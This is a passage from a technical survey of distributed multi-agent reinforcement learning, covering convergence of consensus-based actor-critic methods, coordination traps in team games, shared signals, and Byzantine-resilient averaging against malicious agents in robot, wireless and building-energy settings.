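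The proof can treat the changing policies as nearly fixed because the actor's step size is smaller than the critic's. In their simulation with 20 agents, Zhang and colleagues set the critic's step size to 1/t^0.65 and the actor's to 1/t^0.85 at step t. After 100,000 steps, the actor's step size is a tenth of the critic's. The ratio keeps falling, and in the limit the critics no longer lag behind the current policies.

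### What converges

By the theorem, all critics converge with probability 1 to the same parameters under any fixed joint policy. A central critic with the same features would reach these parameters if it received every reward.

When the agents also update their policies, the policy parameters converge with probability 1 to a stable stationary point of the approximated objective. At such a point, the updates computed from the critics' estimates average zero or would only push the parameters beyond limits the designer set. The agents' policies can still differ, so one robot may learn to step aside while another learns to go ahead.

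The critics can agree completely and still be wrong. The direction in which agent i changes its policy is the true best direction plus

E[(Q(s, a; ω) − Q(s, a)) ψᵢ],

where ω stands for the parameters on which the critics agree. This extra term is small if the critics are accurate, and then the policies end up near a local optimum. But ten parameters may not be enough to approximate 21 million values well, and averaging does nothing to fix this. Even with a perfect critic, a stationary point may be far worse than the best joint policy. Distributed Q-learning with tables has a stronger guarantee about the final policy because a table can store every value exactly.

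In the simulation with 20 agents, Zhang and colleagues drew each agent's average reward for every combination of state and joint action at random between 0 and 4. In each round, a random fifth of the possible links worked. Both versions of the algorithm reached the same long-run average reward as central training with the same kind of critic. The agents' critics matched each other long before the policies settled, but took longer than a central critic to reach their final values.

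Zhang and colleagues also tried neural networks with 24 hidden units in a task where ten agents each had to reach their own landmark without colliding. The agents learned slightly more slowly than with central training, but their average reward over ten runs came close to it. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because the critics were not linear and the step sizes were constant.

### Neural-network critics

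John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 1997 that temporal-difference learning with a nonlinear critic can fail to converge even for a single agent. With several agents, the critics' parameters also have to match well enough for the agents to average them.

*Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (Dai, Mo and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems by restricting the networks. All critics have one hidden layer and start with the same random parameters. Their output weights are identical and never change. If an update moves the parameters more than a set distance from their starting values, the algorithm brings them back within that distance. If the hidden layer is wide enough, such a network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters. The proof therefore extends the linear theory to critics that are nearly linear in their parameters, but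 does not cover neural networks in general.

Dai and colleagues claim global convergence, meaning that the policies approach the best performance possible with their type of policy. Their theorem limits the gap between the best performance and the policies' performance, averaged over all K policy updates. The limit is a sum of several terms:

- One term shrinks in proportion to 1/√K as the agents make more policy updates.
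- Another shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the number of samples used for each policy update. More training does not reduce it.
- The remaining terms shrink as the critics train for longer between policy updates and as their hidden layers get wider.

The term for width shrinks slowly as the number of hidden units per agent, m, grows. It is proportional to m^(−(2p − 1)/8), where p is a scaling constant in the network's design. If p is at most 1, halving this term takes at least 256 times as many hidden units.

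The theorem also requires two strong conditions at every policy update. First, the true Q of the current policies must belong to a class of functions that infinitely wide versions of these networks can represent. Second, a function that compares how often the best policy and the current one reach each situation must belong to the same class. Nobody can check the second condition before training, because it involves the unknown best policy.

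The first condition rules out many coordination problems, because each critic is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's action. The XOR game, which rewards two agents only for choosing differently, is an example. Suppose a critic gives the value f(L) or f(R) to the first agent's choice of left or right, and g(L) or g(R) to the second's. To get the rewards right, it needs

f(L) + g(R) = 1 and f(R) + g(L) = 1, but f(L) + g(L) = 0 and f(R) + g(R) = 0.

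Adding the first two equations gives f(L) + f(R) + g(L) + g(R) = 2, but adding the last two gives 0 for the same sum, so even wider networks could not satisfy all four. Zhang and colleagues' linear critics can represent this game if their features describe combinations of actions, such as "the agents chose differently".

Dai and colleagues tested their algorithm on six simulated robots that travel through a network of paths. Each robot loses 0.5 per step until it arrives, and up to another 0.5 if others take the same path at the same time. The robots' communication links alternated between two patterns. In one test all six started at the same place, and in another they started in pairs at three places. In both tests, the algorithm performed nearly as well as a central algorithm proven to reach the optimum. It also took less time to train, because the central algorithm calculates exact gradients.

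The penalty for sharing a path makes the value of one robot's move depend on the others' moves, so a sum of separate terms probably cannot represent that value exactly. If so, the simulation shows that the algorithm can work where its theorem does not apply, but it does not confirm the theorem.

### Averaging rewards on a shared radio channel

Zhang and colleagues' theorem describes what happens after unlimited training. In *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization*, Oh and colleagues (2025) sought bounds on the error after a finite number of steps, for wireless devices that share one radio channel. If two devices transmit at once, their packets collide and both must try again. Each device decides whether to transmit or wait, and its reward falls with the time since its last successful transmission and with the number of packets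 in its queue.

The devices average their rewards over several rounds before they update their critics. Each device then has an estimate of the team's reward and trains its own critic on it. Over three rounds, a device sends each neighbour three numbers instead of the critic's full list of parameters. If four devices form a ring and use equal weights of 1/3, three rounds reduce the disagreement to 1/27 of its initial size, or about 4%.

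Oh and colleagues simulated four devices with three rounds of averaging per update and repeated the training 20 times. They compared the result with central training and with three methods without learning.

| Method | Total throughput (Mbps) | Slowest and fastest device (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit with a fixed probability | 39.8 | 5.4 and 15.0 |
| Random wait, with a range that doubles after each collision | 45.6 | 4.6 and 20.1 |
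| Random wait from a fixed range | 50.0 | 7.4 and 18.0 |
| Learning with a central critic | 58.1 | 13.1 and 15.3 |
| Learning with averaged rewards | 57.7 | 13.1 and 15.3 |

The difference between the two learning methods is smaller than the variation between runs. So on this small network, averaging rewards worked about as well as central training, and it needed no central computer.

The theorems give less support than these results suggest. The bound on the critics' error contains a term that grows with the number of updates unless the number of averaging rounds grows too. For four devices in a ring, with the simulation's critic step size and little discounting, keeping this term constant takes about one extra averaging round for every six updates. A run of thousands of updates would then need hundreds of rounds per update, while the simulation used three. The bound is probably much higher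 than the actual error, but as it stands it does not explain why three rounds were enough.

Oh and colleagues' theorem for the policies concerns only the neighbourhood of a stationary point, although they describe the result as global convergence. It gives an upper bound on the squared size of the gradient, which is zero at a stationary point. Part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T steps, but another part is constant. For four devices, that constant is at least 288 times the square of the largest possible reward. Neither training nor averaging reduces it, so the theorem does not show that the policies get close to a stationary point.

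### Agreeing on a price during operation

The agents in these three studies average during training. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026), agents train separately and average while they operate. The paper studies buildings that buy electricity and must together keep their average use below a limit c.

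Each building pays an imaginary price λ for every unit it takes from the grid, on top of the real cost. During training, it experiences many different prices and learns a policy that takes the price as an input. In operation, each building i keeps its own copy λᵢ of the price and updates it in two steps. First, it changes the price to

λᵢ + α(uᵢ − c/N), or to zero if this is negative,

where uᵢ is its current use, N is the number of buildings and α is a step size. The price therefore rises when the building uses more than an equal share of the limit. The building then moves its price towards the average of its neighbours' prices.

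Suppose three buildings have a total limit of 12 and use 3, 3 and 6. Their total use equals the limit, so the price should stay the same. Without the averaging step, the third building's price would rise by 2α every time, because it uses more than its share of 4, while the other two prices would fall by α each. Averaging cancels out these changes.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested this with simulated buildings that have solar panels and batteries and can postpone some of their demand. Two of the buildings had twice the normal demand. Total use was limited to 27% of peak demand. With averaging, the prices converged and the buildings met their demand. Without it, the two high-demand buildings' prices rose to the maximum of 15, and total use stayed below the limit only because the buildings postponed demand indefinitely. With a limit of 20%, even averaging did not produce a workable solution.

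A fixed price would have been difficult to find in advance. The researchers trained agents with 414 combinations of this price and a second penalty for unmet demand, and only seven kept grid use below the 27% limit without a growing backlog.

The theorem limits the long-run disagreement between the prices to

ασ ρᴸ/(1 − ρᴸ),

where L is the number of averaging rounds per step, ρ is again the fraction of the disagreement that one round leaves, and σ limits how far a building's use can differ from the average. The expression has the same form as the one for disagreement between critics. Here, though, the step size stayed constant in the experiments, so the theorem promises only approximate agreement. A further result turns this into a limit on how far the buildings can exceed c. It assumes that a small change in price causes only a small change in use, and that the trained policies are close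 to optimal.

The method scales well because it assumes that no agent's actions affect another agent's state or reward. The buildings interact only through the shared limit, so each can train alone, and buildings of the same type can share a policy. The researchers ran the method with 1,000 agents and reported a cost within 0.2% of a central controller's. The assumption does not hold for the robots in the corridor, cars at a crossing or devices on a shared radio channel.

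The limit on excess use also assumes that the average price approaches the correct one, which may not happen on an uneven network. Plain averages again give more influence to agents with more neighbours, so in a line of three buildings, the middle one counts twice as much as either of the others. If the buildings use 6, 1 and 6 with a limit of 12, their total of 13 is too high. But the weighted average is 3.5, below the equal share of 4, so the price tends to fall when it should rise. Balanced weights, such as those for the line of three in Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, would remove this bias.

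## Why shared value estimates do not guarantee the best joint action

The agents in the previous section averaged their critics so that each could judge an action by its effect on the whole team. But even if all the critics agree and are exactly right, the agents can learn the wrong joint action. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, show this with a game small enough to solve by hand.

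### A trap for two agents

Two agents each choose a or b. The team earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Suppose the first agent chooses a with probability p and the second, independently, with probability q. The expected reward is

J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

The gradient shows how J changes when one agent changes its probability and the other does not:

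∂J/∂p = 3q − 1 and ∂J/∂q = 3p − 1.

The first agent gains from choosing *a* more often only if the second chooses *a* more than a third of the time. If both agents start with a probability of choosing *a* below 1/3, both gradients are negative. Both probabilities then fall, which makes the gradients more negative, until both agents always choose *b*.

In the table, both agents start with the same probability, and each step adds half the gradient while keeping the probability between 0 and 1.

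| Step | Probability of a | Expected reward | Probability of a | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The reward rises at every step in both runs, so someone who watched only the first run would see nothing wrong. Once both agents always choose b, neither can improve the result alone, because the reward drops to zero if only one of them switches to a.

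If the agents start on different sides of 1/3 and take small steps, they end at (b, b) whenever p + q is below 2/3. Over all starting probabilities drawn uniformly at random, they end there 2/9 of the time. Untrained networks often start near one half, which leads to (a, a) here, but the threshold moves closer to one half in larger teams. If ten agents earn 2 only when all choose a and 1 only when all choose b, they end up all choosing b whenever each starts with a probability of choosing a below about 0.48.

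### Correct values, wrong actions

In a one-step game, the value of a joint action is its reward, so we can give both agents the same table of exact values: 2 for (a, a), 1 for (b, b) and 0 for the other two. Averaging their estimates would change nothing, because they already agree.

Suppose both agents choose a 30% of the time and judge action a by the advantage defined in the previous section. If the partner chooses a, action a is worth 2 and the agent's usual behaviour is worth 0.6, so the advantage is 1.4. If the partner chooses b, action a is worth 0 and the usual behaviour is worth 0.7, so the advantage is −0.7. The average advantage is 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.7 = −0.07, so the agent correctly judges a to be worse than its usual behaviour while its partner behaves this way. The convergence theorem for networked actor-critic methods still holds, because it guarantees only convergence to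 a stationary point, such as (b, b).

A central learner that sets the probabilities of joint actions directly does not get stuck at (b, b). If it always chooses (b, b) and then moves 10% of the probability to (a, a), the expected reward rises from 1 to 1.1. Independent agents cannot make (a, a) more likely without also making mismatched actions more likely. If each chooses a 10% of the time, they both choose it only 1% of the time and choose different actions 18% of the time, so the expected reward falls to 0.83. Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues more generally in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating a team as one agent that chooses joint actions is correct for a central planner but "silently false for independent learners".

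Since both agents have the table, they could look up the largest entry and play their parts in it instead of following gradients. That works in this game, but large teams have too many joint actions to search. Agents can also choose differently when the top entries are nearly tied. Suppose (a, a) and (b, b) were both worth 2. Averaging usually leaves small differences after a finite number of rounds, so one agent might estimate 2.001 and 1.999 while the other estimates 1.999 and 2.001. They would then choose different actions and get no reward. Approximate agreement on values does not ensure that the agents choose the same joint action, so they need another step, such as a vote on complete joint actions.

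### The same trap in a network

The game has a single state, and its reward depends on both agents' actions. In the more restricted networks that Zhang, Shi and colleagues study, each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, and agents affect each other only through their states. The paper therefore includes a second example that meets these restrictions.

Each agent has a home, a meeting place and a bonus place. At home, it can work for a reward of 1 or set off for the meeting place and receive no reward. If both agents are at the meeting place together, each moves to the bonus place with probability 0.9 and receives a reward of 10 there. The team's average reward per step is about 6.18 if both agents always set off and 1.87 if both always stay to work.

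Learning that starts close enough to the second policy still converges to it. If each agent sets off with a small probability ε, the expected penalty for waiting alone is proportional to ε, but the chance that both set off together is proportional to ε², so for small ε the penalty outweighs the gain from setting off together.

### A zero gradient that proves little

At (b, b), neither agent could do better by changing its action alone. When agents see only part of the state, the gradient can be zero even though one agent could do better by changing its policy alone.

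The paper's example amounts to a cart on a track with three positions. One agent pushes the cart left or right at every step but cannot see where it is, and a push against the end of the track has no effect. The team earns 1 whenever the cart is at either end. If the agent pushes left with probability p, the long-run average reward is

J = 1 − 1/(1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p).

At p = 1/2, the cart spends a third of its time in each position, so J is 2/3. The gradient is zero there, but if the agent pushes left only a quarter of the time, J rises by about 0.10 to 10/13. If it always pushes the same way, the cart stays at one end and J reaches 1.

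Pushing left has an advantage of 1/3 when the cart is at the left end, 0 in the middle and −1/3 at the right end. An agent that cannot tell these positions apart has to push left with the same probability in all three, so the gain at the left end and the loss at the right end cancel out. More accurate values would not help, because these are already exact.

This trap seems less dangerous in practice than the first. Since p = 1/2 is the lowest point on the curve, a small random error in the gradient moves the agent off it, and further learning moves the agent farther away. The example matters mainly for interpreting theorems, because a proof that the gradient becomes small does not rule out the worst policy available.

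### What training can guarantee

Zhang, Shi and colleagues prove convergence for a method in which each agent's policy uses only that agent's state, while its critic uses the states and actions of all agents within k links. To update its policy, an agent adds up the estimates of the critics in that neighbourhood. The agents do not average their critics' parameters.

Ignoring everyone further away is reasonable only if distant agents have little influence. To measure this, take the largest change in the probabilities of an agent's next state that its own state and action can cause, and add the largest change that each neighbour's state can cause. The theorems require this total to be at most some ρ below 1 for every agent. Anything more than k links away can then change the value of an agent's own future rewards by at most

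r̄ρᵏ⁺¹/(1 − ρ),

where r̄ is the largest possible reward for one agent. With r̄ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, this limit is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.125 for k = 3. With ρ = 0.9, reaching 0.125 takes k = 41.

The condition is strict. A simulated robot that always moves exactly where its controller sends it has a total of at least 1 before counting any neighbours, because its own action fully determines its next position. The condition suits systems where chance strongly affects how each agent changes, such as machines that may break down whatever their operators do.

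The main theorem limits the expected squared gradient at the best step of a training run of T steps. When the step sizes shrink over time, the limit has three parts:

- **Training:** this part shrinks more slowly than 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes more than 16 times as many steps.
- **Simple critics:** the critics are linear, and an error remains if their features cannot represent the values.
- **Limited neighbourhoods:** this part is proportional to ρ²⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, so it shrinks as agents see further.

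Only the first part shrinks with more training. The proof also assumes that the influence of the starting state fades at a minimum rate under every policy and that the critics' parameters stay bounded. Unlike the earlier result for averaged critics, the theorem covers a finite amount of data, but it still guarantees only a small gradient, so both of the failures above remain possible.

A larger neighbourhood can also make learning worse, because the critic has to summarise more agents with the same number of parameters. Zhang, Shi and colleagues simulated 8 to 64 maintenance units, each of which decides whether to intervene to stay healthy. When the units were arranged in lines and their critics had 16 features, the average reward per unit was 0.68 for k = 1 but 0.39 for k = 3. With 32 features, k = 3 did as well as k = 1. On square grids, neighbourhoods of two or three links needed 64 features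 to match k = 1.

### Rewarding randomness

One way to remove the trap is to change the objective. Entropy measures how random a choice is. For one agent in the two-action game, it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero if the agent always makes the same choice and largest at p = 1/2. Adding ι(H(p) + H(q)) to J, where ι is a weight, means that always choosing b can no longer be a maximum. Near p = 0, a little more randomness adds more entropy than it costs in reward.

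In larger problems, each agent receives this entropy bonus for each of its states, with a fixed positive weight per state. Zhang, Shi and colleagues prove that if ι is large enough, the expected gap between the final policy's value and the best value under the new objective shrinks geometrically, down to a floor that depends on the step sizes and the critics' errors. The theorem also assumes that every action's probability stays at or above some minimum δ during training. The entropy term curves downwards everywhere, and a large ι makes this curvature outweigh any upward curvature in J, so the combined objective has a single peak.

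The amount of reward lost this way depends on the weight ι. In the two-agent game, ι = 1/3 is enough to leave a single stationary point. The agents then choose action *a* 99.7% of the time and earn 1.99 on average, so they escape the trap with almost no loss of reward.

The theorem does not guarantee such a good result, because its formula for a sufficient weight has to cover the worst case. For this game, the formula gives a weight of about 160. The game breaks the network's rule about rewards, but the curvature calculation does not need that rule. With this weight, global convergence is guaranteed, but the agents converge to a policy in which both choose action a 50.1% of the time and earn about 0.75, less than the 1 they would have earned in the trap.

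Zhang, Shi and colleagues also give a general upper limit on the loss in original reward. It equals the remaining gap in the new objective plus the weight ι times the sum of the logarithms of the agents' numbers of actions. For the game with a weight of one third, the second term is 0.46, far above the actual loss of 0.01. With a weight of 160, it is 222, too large to be informative in a game whose largest reward is 2. Designers who use entropy would have to find a useful weight by experiment.

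Other remedies change how agents learn without changing the objective for the final policy. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) biases each agent's estimates towards higher-reward outcomes. In a two-agent grid world, ordinary learning concentrated on a mediocre meeting point that was less sensitive to a partner's mistakes, and the optimistic version reduced this tendency. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado, 2025) uses a central policy to choose joint actions that appear too rarely in the training data. This made learning more reliable in several games. The method corrects sampling errors, but the trap described above exists even with exact gradients.

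### Choosing with a common signal

Independent agents cannot move 10% of their joint probability from (b, b) to (a, a), but agents with a common signal can. Suppose a signal shows A with probability s and B otherwise, and both agents take the action it shows. Their expected reward is 2s + (1 − s) = 1 + s, which rises with s, so learning leads to (a, a) from any starting value of s.

The agents first have to learn to follow the signal. If both choose action a less than a third of the time whatever the signal shows, they end up at (b, b) for every value. A signal with more values gives them more chances to avoid this. If a signal has three values and the agents' starting probabilities for each are random and independent, the chance that all three lead to (b, b) is (2/9)³, or about 1%. Learning can then make a successful value more common.

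*Bridging MARL to SARL*, by Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), builds a common signal into a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It works in four stages:

1. An encoder reads all the agents' observations together and produces a list of numbers for each agent.
2. The network compresses these lists into one vector, from which the critic estimates the team's future reward.
3. A decoder refines the vector repeatedly, by default as many times as there are agents, and the network combines all the versions into a "consensus" vector.
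4. Each agent's action depends on its own encoded observation and the consensus vector, and all the agents choose at the same time.

Here, consensus means that the agents share an input. They do not exchange proposals or vote. The algorithm trains the network as if the whole team were a single agent.

In an earlier design, the Multi-Agent Transformer, agents choose in sequence, each seeing the earlier choices. Zhao and colleagues argue that this can fail in a game where the reward is 100 if both agents choose B, 1 if both choose A, −100 if the first chooses B and the second A, and 0 otherwise. While the second agent still chooses at random, the first agent's average reward is 0 for B and 0.5 for A, so it may stop choosing B before the second has learned to choose B in response. With a consensus vector, they argue, a bad result counts against the current vector instead of against B in general.

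The gap in this argument is that the network computes the vector deterministically, so the same observations always give the same vector, and the agents then choose independently. In a game with one state, p and q therefore again fully describe the agents' behavior. Small steps along the exact gradient never lower the expected reward, however the network produces these probabilities. But every continuous path from p = q = 0.25, where the reward in the first game is 0.69, to (a, a) must cross the line p + q = 2/3, where the reward is at most 0.67. So the trap remains, although random errors during training may help the network escape it.

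Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their network cannot correlate agents' actions for a given observation. They show that a random consensus signal could, and that a signal with d possible values can produce exactly the joint distributions that are mixtures of d distributions in which the agents act independently. Always choosing (a, a) requires one signal value, and switching between (a, a) and (b, b) requires two. They left the random version for future work because it made training less stable.

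A shared vector also does not distinguish identical agents, because the encoder ignores their order and they share parameters. Two agents with the same observation would therefore still succeed at most half the time in the XOR game.

The paper's theorems are about what the network can represent. Roughly, suppose that once the consensus vector is known, the value of a joint action is close to a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's action. Agents that each maximise their own term then come close to the best joint action. This may suit tasks where agents affect each other mainly through a few totals, such as prices or congestion. But the theorem assumes that the network has found a good vector, and there is no proof that training will find one.

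Another theorem explains why the decoder reuses the same parameters in every refinement round. If each round halves the remaining error, reaching 1% of the initial error takes 7 rounds. If each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, it takes 44. An ordinary encoder would need a separate layer for each round, while the decoder needs only more computing time. This again assumes that the decoder can carry out a round that reduces the error in this way.

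Zhao and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks: three battles in the game StarCraft II, three simulated robots whose joints are separate agents, and three football exercises. They compared it with five other methods, using five random seeds for each. It did best on most tasks, and on all nine after further training. But the further training started from an already trained network, which gave the resulting versions a head start over the other methods.

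The comparison with Triple-BERT is probably the most informative, because its network also receives all the observations but has no consensus vector. Another baseline, MAPPO, lets each agent act only on its own observation, so a better score than MAPPO's may just reflect more information. Removing the refinement rounds also reduced performance, which suggests that the vector helps, but not that it solves the selection problem in the two-agent game.

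### What the signal requires when agents act

Agents can use a signal during training that they no longer need afterwards. Once the two agents in the first game have learned to choose a, they can switch the signal off. More generally, a purely random signal cannot raise the best possible score of a team with one shared reward. The team's average score is the average of its scores under each value of the signal, so at least one value does as well as the average, and the agents could always act as if they had received that value.

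If a team wants to randomise together, it can agree on the random numbers in advance. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) uses one random seed for a whole episode and notes that the seed can correlate the players' choices arbitrarily. The agents need to receive the seed once and stay synchronised, but they do not have to send messages while they act.

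A signal that depends on the current situation needs more communication, unless every agent can see that situation. Zhao and colleagues' network needs every agent's observation at every step. With six agents, a central computer would receive six observations and send six replies per step, and it could just as well send the actions themselves. Without a central computer, each agent could run its own copy of the network, but the agents would have to send each other a total of 30 observations per step. A lost message could leave two agents with different consensus vectors, and exchanging confirmations could not give them common knowledge that their vectors match. Zhao and colleagues list communication overhead and the failure of a central computer among the method's limitations.

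Signals can also be less frequent. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a coordinator that sees the state of the whole team, possibly delayed or simplified, and sends each agent a goal or role every k steps. Between signals, each agent acts on its own observations and the last signal it received. For ten agents over 1,000 steps, a signal every 50 steps takes 200 messages from the coordinator, compared with 10,000 for a signal at every step and 10 for a single signal at the start. These counts exclude the agents' reports to the coordinator.

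Lee and colleagues argue for using a coordinator in warehouses and similar systems, where an operator already monitors the whole team. If the task changes after training, agents without a channel to the coordinator may have no way to find out which joint plan now applies, and longer training cannot supply that information. Lee and colleagues do not test this approach in experiments. They also accept that a coordinator adds delay and a new point of failure, and that agents may do better without one if they affect each other only weakly or have unreliable links.

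## Malicious agents in reinforcement learning with an averaging step

The three robots in the corridor can learn what is good for the team because each averages its critic's parameters with its neighbours'. Rewards are private, so a robot cannot check its neighbours' parameters against the rewards they received. If one robot's parameters reflect only its own reward, the other two may learn to clear the way for it, however much this lowers their own rewards.

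### One agent that does not listen

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) showed in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* that an agent can carry out such an attack just by skipping the averaging step. They started from the version of Zhang, Yang and colleagues' algorithm in which agents average both a critic and a formula for the team's reward. The attacker otherwise runs the same program as the others and sends them its real parameters, but it learns only from its own reward because it doesn't average its parameters with theirs. A robot whose radio could send but not receive would have the same effect.

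Suppose three agents in a line always receive rewards of 0, 3 and 12, and each keeps one number as its estimate of the team's average reward. In every round, an agent moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards its own reward, and then averages with its neighbours using weights of 1/3. If all three follow the rule and α is small, they settle close to 5. If agent 3 skips the averaging, they settle here:

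| Step size α | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.84 | 8.79 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 11.19 | 11.49 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 11.91 | 11.95 | 12 |

The honest agents' own rewards affect their estimates in proportion to α, but the effect of averaging does not weaken as α shrinks. The convergence proof for honest agents requires α to shrink towards zero, which here gives agent 3 complete control. An agent that never changes its value has the same power in ordinary averaging. Agent 3's estimates do change while it learns, but nothing the other agents send affects their final values.

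For linear critics, Figura and colleagues proved that under fixed policies, every agent's critic parameters converge with probability 1 to those that a critic would learn from the attacker's reward alone. They also proved that when the agents update their policies too, the whole network converges to a local optimum of the attacker's objective, as far as the critics can represent it. The agents agree perfectly in the end, so checking for disagreement would not reveal the attack.

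In the simulation, five agents moved on a 6 by 6 grid, each with its own target. At every step, an agent lost a point for each cell between it and its target and another for each agent it collided with. After 200 training episodes without an attacker, all five reached their targets. With one attacker, only the attacker reached its target. The attacker's reward hardly depended on where the other agents were, so they could learn little from that reward except to keep out of the attacker's way. The attack worked even though the agents used neural networks, which the theorems do not cover.

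### Why trimming is not enough

The obvious defence is the trimming filter, which protects the averaging of single numbers. Figura and colleagues thought it was unclear whether such protection would extend to functions that agents learn together from private rewards.

One obstacle is that honest agents can persistently receive different rewards. Approximate agreement accepts any value within the range of the honest agents' values, but in reinforcement learning the agents want the average of the honest rewards, including unusual ones. Suppose four agents always receive rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 4, and one of them may be Byzantine. If it is the fourth, an acceptable estimate lies between 1 and 2. If it is the first, an acceptable estimate lies between 2 and 4. When the Byzantine agent follows the rule exactly, the two middle agents cannot tell these cases apart, so they have to settle on 2, the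 only value acceptable in both. The honest average is 5/3 in the first case and 8/3 in the second. When the fourth agent is Byzantine, the first agent is honest but its reward has no influence on the estimate.

Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, used examples like this to prove that no algorithm can always recover the honest agents' average, even if all agents can communicate directly. An algorithm also cannot guarantee that every honest agent influences the result. With eight honest agents and two Byzantine ones, it can guarantee influence to at most six of the eight. A learned filter cannot avoid this limit, just as it cannot avoid the limits on Byzantine agreement. Honest agents can still agree with each other. Hairi and colleagues proved that trimming leads them to a shared value when their critics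 have a single parameter, although that value may never converge.

The other obstacle is that a critic has many parameters, which are only meaningful in combination. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states, which here are equally common. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in the first state, and −3, −2 and −1 in the second. The agents describe the team's average reward with two parameters, the reward in the first state and the change from the first state to the second. The correct values are 2 and −4. A Byzantine agent always sends 5 and −10, and the honest agents drop the largest and smallest value of each parameter.

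For the first parameter, the honest agents drop the false 5 and the lowest honest value, so agents 2 and 3 determine the result. For the second, they drop the false −10 and the highest honest value, so agents 1 and 2 determine it. The second parameter stops changing when the estimate for the second state reaches −2.5, the average reward of agents 1 and 2 there. But agents 2 and 3 receive −1.5 on average in that state, so their updates there keep raising the first parameter. Their updates in the first state lower it towards 2.5, and the two effects balance at 3.5. All three agents then estimate a team average of 3.5 in the first state, where none of them receives more than 3.

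Trimming each parameter separately does not keep the function within the range of the honest agents' functions. It also removes a lot of information from honest agents. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) points out that an agent that drops the q largest and q smallest values of every parameter loses at least q honest values per parameter. Stricter filters that work on whole vectors exist, but they need more agents than a critic has parameters.

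### Reducing each message to one number

Figura, Lin and colleagues avoid the second obstacle with a fact about linear critics that share the same features. In any given state, an honest agent can only move its parameters in one direction, which the features determine. Its reward affects only how far it moves. A receiver can therefore turn each message into a single number, the error that would explain it:

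φ · (received parameters − own parameters) / (α|φ|²),

where φ is the list of features, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and |φ|² is the sum of the squared features.

In the two-state example, both features equal 1 in the second state. Suppose the honest agents all hold the parameters 2 and −4, and α is 0.1. Agent 3 receives −1 where it expected −2, so its error is 1, and it sends 2.1 and −3.9. The receiver computes (0.1 + 0.1)/(0.1 × 2) = 1, which is agent 3's error. The Byzantine message of 5 and −10 becomes (3 − 6)/0.2 = −15. The receiver then drops up to H errors above its own and up to H below it, and updates its parameters using the average of the rest. A Byzantine agent can only propose a step in the direction that honest learning would take, and the filter discards the step if it is extreme. In the example, this removes the overestimate. The calculation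 recovers a neighbour's error exactly only if both agents held the same parameters before the update, so it becomes more accurate as they approach agreement.

This method tolerates up to H Byzantine agents, which may send any message to any agent and take any action in the environment. The network must be (2H + 1)-robust, the same condition as for trimming single numbers, regardless of how many parameters the critics have. The honest agents' critics then agree with probability 1 and converge to a neighbourhood of the values they would learn from the honest average reward. Their policies end up near a local optimum for the honest team. The size of the critics' neighbourhood depends on how much the honest agents' rewards differ, as the impossibility result suggests. If the honest agents all receive the same reward, their critics converge to exactly the values for that reward, despite false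 messages.

The experiments again used five agents on a 6 by 6 grid, with 10,000 training episodes of 20 steps and five runs per scenario.

| What one of the agents did | Effect on the others without trimming |
|---|---|
| Cooperated | None |
| Ignored the others' parameters | They served its objective |
| Always sent the same parameters | They performed poorly |
| Trained its shared critic on the negative of the others' rewards | They learned to reduce their own rewards |

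With H = 1, the honest agents performed well in every scenario. The theorem does not fully explain this, because the agents used neural networks. Only the output layer used the new filter, while the hidden layers used the parameter-by-parameter trimming that failed in the two-state example. An attacker that targets the hidden layers might do better than the three in the table.

### Comparing copies instead of discarding extremes

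Trimming causes another error, even when it removes every false value. Agent A may keep B's value while B discards A's, so the link works in only one direction and the weights become unbalanced. Xie, Mou and Sundaram (2021), in *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning*, studied distributed tabular Q-learning and noted that one-way links that change over time can prevent it from reaching the exact optimum, even without attackers. They also proved that a version with trimming ends up near the optimum under attack, which is close enough to choose the right action wherever the actions' values differ by enough.

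In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Lee and Panagou (April 2026) present a filter that does not depend on how extreme a value is. They assume that every agent is honest but that an attacker can alter or block messages on up to F links in each round of communication. Each update takes two rounds. In the first, every agent sends its neighbours its value for the current state and action. In the second, it passes on the values it has received, labelled with their owners. An agent accepts a value if at least 3F + 1 copies match.

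This threshold is safe because attacks on F links in the first round can leave up to 2F agents holding a false value, which they unknowingly pass on. Attacks in the second round can add F more false copies, for a total of at most 3F. For true values to be accepted, two agents that exchange values need at least 6F + 1 routes of one or two links between them. Attacks can corrupt 2F of these routes in the first round and F in the second, which leaves at least 3F + 1 true copies. Every other pair of agents must have no such routes, so that an attacker cannot get a value accepted in one direction only. The pairs that exchange values must connect the whole group.

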